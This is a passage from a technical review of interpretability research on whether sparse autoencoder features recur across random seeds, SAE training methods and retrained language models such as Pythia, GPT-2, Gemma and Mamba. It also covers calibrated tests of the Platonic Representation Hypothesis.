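Crowded latents recurred more often, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They thought that SAEs trained from any seed would have to learn an isolated direction but could represent a crowded region in different ways. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, the 20 features crowded into one plane were the ones that failed to recur. Different choices of axes within a small shared subspace may therefore explain less of the instability in real SAEs than that example suggests.

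Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder directions, so the link between them could come from geometry alone. To check, the researchers applied a random rotation to the comparison dictionary, which keeps the angles within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the first one. No pair then reached a cosine of 0.7, so they labelled the best-matching latents as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

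Stable latents were active on the same tokens as their best matches, with a median correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. For second-best matches, the median was at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded latents were matching their true counterparts rather than neighbours of those counterparts.

The classifier can be reused on other models:

| Model tested | Classifier from Pythia 70M | Classifier trained on that model |
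|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Getting these scores requires rescaling the statistics to the new model, which can be done without stability labels. Without rescaling, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, below chance, because the reconstruction statistic varies 142 times as widely there as in Pythia 70M. Training length is a bigger obstacle. A classifier fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion.

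### Penalising large weights

Other researchers change the training itself. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, the loss for a TopK SAE becomes

||x − x̂||² + λ(||E||² + ||D||²)

where ||E||² and ||D||² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The language-model SAEs fix the length of each decoder direction at one, so ||D||² is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. If a latent barely improves the reconstruction, training can lower the loss by shrinking its encoder weights to zero.

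On Pythia 70M with k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The share of live latents that strictly matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number of matched latents also rose, from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so the penalty did more than remove unmatched latents.

The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from ending up with a suitable dictionary size. In line with the earlier evidence on width, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs with different seeds shared 91.8% of their latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest also had a larger k. Training ordinary SAEs with about 1,700 latents would test this explanation, but the researchers left this to future work.

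The unregularised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Under 10% of their live latents matched by decoder direction alone, and the penalty raised this to about 50%. The ordinary SAEs in the neighbour-crowding study, trained on the same model but half as wide, reached 64% after a billion tokens. A smaller dictionary or longer training might therefore achieve as much consistency without the penalty.

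The researchers also tested steering by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generated text and checking whether the text moved towards the expected concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the regularised SAE. They could steer only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 sampled from the regularised SAE had none. If those count as failures, its success rate is 8.0%.

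### Building directions from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the decoder directions can point. They sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and take the average of each, c₁, c₂ and so on. Every direction must then have the form

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + r

where the weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1. The correction r is zero in the strict version and has a limited length in the relaxed one.

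On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, while explained variance fell only from 89.52% to 89.34%. The dictionary became more redundant: its two most similar directions had a cosine of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text but could not get competitive reconstructions.

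*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the agreement to a shared starting point. Each latent starts at one of the cluster averages, and every run uses the same averages, so the dictionaries are identical before training. On Pythia 160M, the distance between two such runs (one minus the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest counterpart, averaged over latents) stayed at zero throughout training. When the runs started from different random dictionaries, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

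They therefore distinguish stability, meaning that runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, meaning that runs that start out different become more similar during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features.

Cosines can also be misleading when activations share a large average. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In DINOv2, the mean cosine between cluster averages fell from 0.298 to about zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the overall average. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the released code.

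Fel and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on agreement between runs. They made collages of four objects, trained SAEs on a vision model's activations, and checked whether each kind of object had a latent that indicated its presence. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94.5% accurate and the TopK SAE 81.4%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of kinds, so the TopK SAE had learned little about the objects. Clustering alone scored 76.8%, so the archetypal SAE's advantage probably doesn't come from the cluster averages alone.

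### Rewarding agreement directly

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, put agreement into the loss. In their mutual feature regularisation, several SAEs train at the same time with the added penalty

α × average over pairs of SAEs of (1 − mean maximum cosine)

They also restart an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

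They tested the idea on artificial data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. In two ordinary SAEs, latents that matched each other better also tended to match true features better, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had about 5 to 15 rarely active latents that closely matched latents in the other SAE and resembled no true feature. So SAEs can learn matching latents that don't correspond to true features, even without a penalty that encourages matching. With the full method, these latents disappeared and the SAEs recovered more of the true features.

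On GPT-2, the new method reduced reconstruction error by 17.5% at k = 6 but increased it by 8.6% at k = 30. All these SAEs were poor, probably because they trained on only 2 million tokens. Even with the new method, substituting their reconstructions into GPT-2 raised its next-token loss from 3.12 to over 9. The results therefore give little indication of how the method would affect well-trained SAEs. It also multiplies the training compute, since it trains at least two SAEs at once.

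### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove the freedom to reorder latents. Their loss is a weighted average of

||x − x̂_ℓ||²

over different values of ℓ, where x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ latents in the dictionary. The first latent can help with every one of these reconstructions and the last with only one, so training tends to put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do the same with a few large groups of latents.

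Wang and colleagues present a theorem that this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency, given the spark condition and exact sparse data. However, their proof assumes the frequency ordering without proving it. A rare feature with large values could reduce the error more than a common one with small values, and would then be recovered first.

In artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.479 for ordinary SAEs and 0.814 for ordered ones. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.572 to 0.664. In a second test, with features of nearly equal frequency, ordered and TopK SAEs both scored about 0.9, so the advantage of ordered SAEs depends on the data.

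On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs had more consistent early latents than Matryoshka SAEs but lower average consistency over the whole dictionary. They also reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took more compute to train.

A shared initialization inflated agreement here too. On Pythia 70M, ordered SAEs trained on different datasets from the same seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 and almost identical ordering. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had hardly moved from their starting directions.

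### Checks that agreement cannot pass by itself

When every run shares a constraint, the runs may agree because of that constraint, just as Levins's models may agree because they share an assumption. The constraint may still be a good one, as it seems to be when it helps SAEs recover known features. But evidence that it is good has to come from tests whose results would not improve merely because the runs agree more.

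One such test is whether an SAE recovers known features, which good reconstruction does not guarantee. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes an experiment on artificial activations containing 3,200 features of very different frequencies. Three types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered 43%. A training method could therefore preserve explained variance and still lose most of the right features. Artificial data can also favour a method that shares their assumptions. For example, Wang and colleagues tested ordered latents on features with a built-in order of frequency.

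Tests of causal effect need a random baseline. In the same study, SAEs with partly random components scored 0.73 on a test of targeted changes to a model's behaviour, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Li's removal test is stricter, because random decoder directions always failed it.

An untrained-network control would show how much agreement a method produces when there is nothing learned to find. The table shows which of these checks each study ran on its own method:

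| Method | Known features | Causal effect of latents | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | no | yes, slightly worse | only on ordinary SAEs |
| Prediction from one SAE | no | no | no |
| Weight penalty | no | yes, better steering | no |
| Archetypal SAEs | yes, better | no | no |
| Mutual feature regularisation | yes, better | only for whole reconstructions | no |
| Ordered latents | yes, better in one of two tests | no | no |

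The missing control would require only a copy of the model with random weights and a second round of SAE training. If a method raised agreement as much on the random copy as on the trained model, the gain would probably come from the method rather than from anything the model had learned. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start would agree perfectly before any SAE training, even on the random copy.

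## Retraining the language model itself

All these methods change the SAE but not the language model, so they can't show whether the model would have learned the same features with another seed, dataset or optimiser. The closest counterpart to the grid-cell sweep is to retrain the language model and look for the same features in each new copy.

Testing whether features survive retraining is harder with SAEs than with firing maps. Some latents will be missing from the second model's dictionary simply because a different SAE produced it. Gerasimov and colleagues saw latents go missing when they changed only the SAE's seed.

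### Separating the model from the SAE

A nested design, with several models for each training setting and several SAEs for each model, separates the effects of retraining the model from those of retraining the SAE. Suppose two SAEs on the same model share 60% of their latents, and SAEs on two different models share 45%. Retraining the model then accounts for 15 of the 55 percentage points missing from full overlap. The other 40 are missing even when the model stays the same, so comparing 45% with 100% would overstate how much the models' features differ.

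If a second SAE is equally likely to find any feature the model has, the two models share about 45/60 = 75% of their features. The ratio is also 75% if 60% of the latents are perfectly stable and the rest never recur, but then it applies only to the stable latents, and we can't learn anything about the other 40% from the comparison.

With five models and four SAEs per model, there are 30 pairs of SAEs on the same model and 160 pairs on different models. The 160 pairs still come from only five models, so training more SAEs doesn't make up for having few models. To test a training choice such as the dataset, the researcher adds a second group of models trained on other data. The baseline is now the 45% of latents shared by SAEs on different models within a group. If SAEs on models from different groups share 40%, the change of data has lowered the overlap by five percentage points.

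The SAE settings and the matching rule have to stay the same throughout, because even SAEs trained on the same model can share very few latents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines which latents survive pruning, which removes many of a language model's weights. Under its strict matching rule, SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their latents. A 3% survival rate after pruning would therefore be within the range expected from changing the seed alone.

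### Matching features between models

Directions in separately trained models can't be compared directly, so researchers usually correlate the activations of units or latents on the same text. This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Comparing rare latents takes a lot of text, because a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active only about twice in 20,000 tokens, but about 100 times in a million.

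If one model's activation space is roughly a rotated copy of the other's, another solution is to learn the map between them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. If the rows of A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations on the same tokens, the method finds the rotation R that minimises

‖A₂R − A₁‖

McCann then applied the first model's SAE to the second model's rotated activations. Because both models share one SAE, differences between SAEs can't affect the result, but the test can only find features in the first model's dictionary.

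Without the rotation, the SAE did worse than guessing the average activation from the third layer onwards. With it, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. This does not by itself show that the models share features, because in McCann's smaller test network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94% to 98%. Correlating each latent's activations in the two models is a stricter test. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation from under 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. A rotation therefore explains part of the difference between seeds, but many latents still behave differently.

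A third approach trains a single dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, on several models at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies it to checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Each latent has separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint. If a latent's decoder vector is long for one checkpoint and almost zero for another, the feature is specific to the first. Training a crosscoder also depends on a random seed, so the nested design would need several crosscoders, each trained with a different seed.

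### Single units across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching units in copies of GPT-2 that differed only in seed, with five copies at each of two sizes. They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the other four. They then repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's units, to see whether single units matched better than arbitrary directions. A unit's score is

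excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among units − best match among mixtures)

A unit whose best matches average 0.75 among units and 0.20 among mixtures scores the difference, 0.55, which passes the threshold of 0.5 used by Gurnee and colleagues. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. In the larger GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues varied the random seed because they expected other changes to make models differ more, so these rates should be a rough upper bound on the share of units that would pass under those changes.

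The universal units usually had clear meanings. Some responded to a particular letter, one to a comma in the previous token and another to medical text. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of units that each detect one specific thing.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss, so the models use them.

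The low rates don't contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, because another network could spread the same function over several units.

### SAE latents across seeds and architectures

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) came closest to the nested design in *Towards Universality*. They compared Pythia 160M, a transformer like GPT-2, with a Mamba model of similar size. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones, while Mamba carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the Pile.

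The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model. They ran the models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia latent, found the highest correlation with any latent in the other set of SAEs. They did this at three levels:

| SAEs compared with those on Pythia | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE seed | 0.81 |
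| SAEs on Pythia trained from another seed | also the model's seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | also the architecture | 0.74 |

The first two rows show that most of the drop from 1 to 0.74, the average between transformers and Mamba, occurs without a change in architecture. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the average from 1 to 0.81. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by only 0.02 more.

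The architecture effect could be somewhat larger than it looks. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia 12, so each Pythia latent had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba, which raises the best correlation expected by chance. There also seems to have been only one alternative Pythia model, so we can't tell whether another seed would also have given 0.76. Some latents changed by large amounts that are not visible in the averages. For about one in ten, the match in Mamba was more than 0.22 worse or more than 0.14 better than the match in the other Pythia model.

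The best-matched latents were mostly simple, responding to a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Those with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 tended to be more complex, and those below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs also produce single-token latents on models with random weights, so the good matches for simple latents are weaker evidence of shared learning.

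Some of the best evidence for similarity between transformers and Mamba comes from a computation rather than from latents. Both tend to predict B after text of the form "A B … A". Wang and colleagues replaced internal signals in Mamba one at a time to see which ones affected this prediction. They found that Mamba, like a transformer, combines each token with the one before it, stores the pair and looks it up when the first token appears again. But Mamba stores the pair one position later, at the token after B. This fits the weak universality that Barez and colleagues describe, in which networks share an algorithm but implement it differently.

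### The arrangement of latents in larger models

Even if many latents don't match, those that do may be arranged in similar ways. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents by correlating their activations, then used SVCCA to compare the decoder directions of the paired latents. SVCCA isn't affected by rotation, so it can compare latents from models with different activation spaces.

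For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers shuffled the pairs, so the arrangements are clearly related. However, the researchers had removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, and pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword. Usually only about 10% to 30% of pairs remained, so the 0.70 describes a selected part of the dictionary. They also paired the Gemma latents using only 22,500 tokens, which is too few for rare latents.

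They also compared groups of latents for related concepts. Between Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 and 126 latents for calendar terms scored 0.65. The shuffled scores were 0.15 for emotions and 0.07 for calendar terms, with the smaller group higher because SVCCA can fit a small group more easily by chance. For 21 latents about countries in two Gemma models, the score of 0.39 was not significantly above the shuffled score of 0.17.

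Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with different seeds on one model, Pythia 70M, and got an average score of only 0.376 for the same layer. This can't be meaningfully compared with their higher score for two different models, because they trained the SAEs with different seeds on only 100 million tokens, while the public Pythia SAEs in their main comparisons were trained on about 8 billion. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94.

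A control experiment compared SAEs on the trained Pythia 70M with SAEs on a version with random weights. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and their scores were very low. This shows that a trained model doesn't resemble a random one. Measuring how much agreement the text alone produces would require comparing two random models.

### Do whole representations converge?

A broader claim is that models become more alike as they improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. Huh and colleagues called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. To test it, researchers give two models the same inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and check whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

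Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score higher on many such measures for two reasons that have nothing to do with shared representations. When a layer has many units relative to the number of inputs, unrelated activations look similar by chance. Researchers also often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from (144 for two 12-layer models, 2,304 for two 48-layer models).

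To correct for both, the researchers shuffled one model's inputs so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and again took the best score over all layers. They repeated this many times and set a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is the real score's distance above this threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold to a perfect match of 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 therefore becomes 0.14. Scores below the threshold count as zero.

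Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–text pairs. One standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. A local measure takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also among its ten nearest in the other. About 1% would match by chance. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

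*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once: the neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links the two models share. This agreement also remained after calibration and generally rose with ability. This suggests that whether a measure requires distances to agree matters more than whether it is local or global.

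Agreement weakened when You and colleagues gave less weight to links whose lengths differed between models. Some weakening was inevitable because the weighting was strict. A 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37 at the middle of the three settings they highlight.

These results don't show whether a particular feature recurs, because two models could represent the same captions as similar without having any matching latents. The models also differ in size, architecture, data and loss, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

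### What the retrained models vary

Gurnee and colleagues list the choices one could vary, including the seed, size, architecture, data, loss, optimiser and regularisation. The studies here cover them very unevenly:

| Study | Differences between models | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | seed | single units |
| McCann | seed | latents of one SAE |
| Wang and colleagues | seed, architecture | SAE latents |
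| Lan and colleagues | size, model version, fine-tuning | arrangement of paired latents |
| Gröger and colleagues | nearly everything at once | similarity of inputs |

None of these studies varies the loss, the optimiser or the training data on its own. In the grid-cell sweep, the readout target and its loss mattered most, so features that survive a change of seed may not survive these changes.

The choice of optimiser can also affect what a network learns. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared Muon, Adam and SGD. Networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text, and their features were more useful for new tasks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on the same data, in which two features both predicted the correct label, and found that Muon and ordinary gradient descent favoured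 different ones. So a change of optimiser may make a feature stronger or weaker without removing it, and a rule that only counts matches could fail to detect this.

Barez and colleagues say that controlled changes to the training data are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive. They describe one project that trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text and removed knowledge related to biological hazards. They also cite evidence that models learn to use examples in a prompt only if the training data have certain statistical properties, such as many rare classes. Both results concern what the models can do and don't show which internal features changed.

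Researchers can already use public models to study the effect of the seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training three SAEs on each of the ten models at one size would give 30 pairs of SAEs trained on the same model and 405 pairs trained on different models, without any new language-model training. However, each seed changes both the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training text, so researchers can't separate the two effects using these models.

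Researchers also need to check the runs before counting features in them. Two of the ten largest models had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually poor accuracy. Even among models of the same size with similar accuracy, agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read simple linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations, the classifiers worked about equally well across seeds.

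*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) studies social bias in 25 public models with a billion parameters each, every one trained on a different mixture of text. SAEs trained on the same models could be used to look for features that survive a change of data. But the study uses only one seed per mixture, so a difference between two models could come from the data or from the seed. The ten Pythia seeds can't provide a baseline for differences caused by the seed alone, because those models are smaller and were trained on other text.
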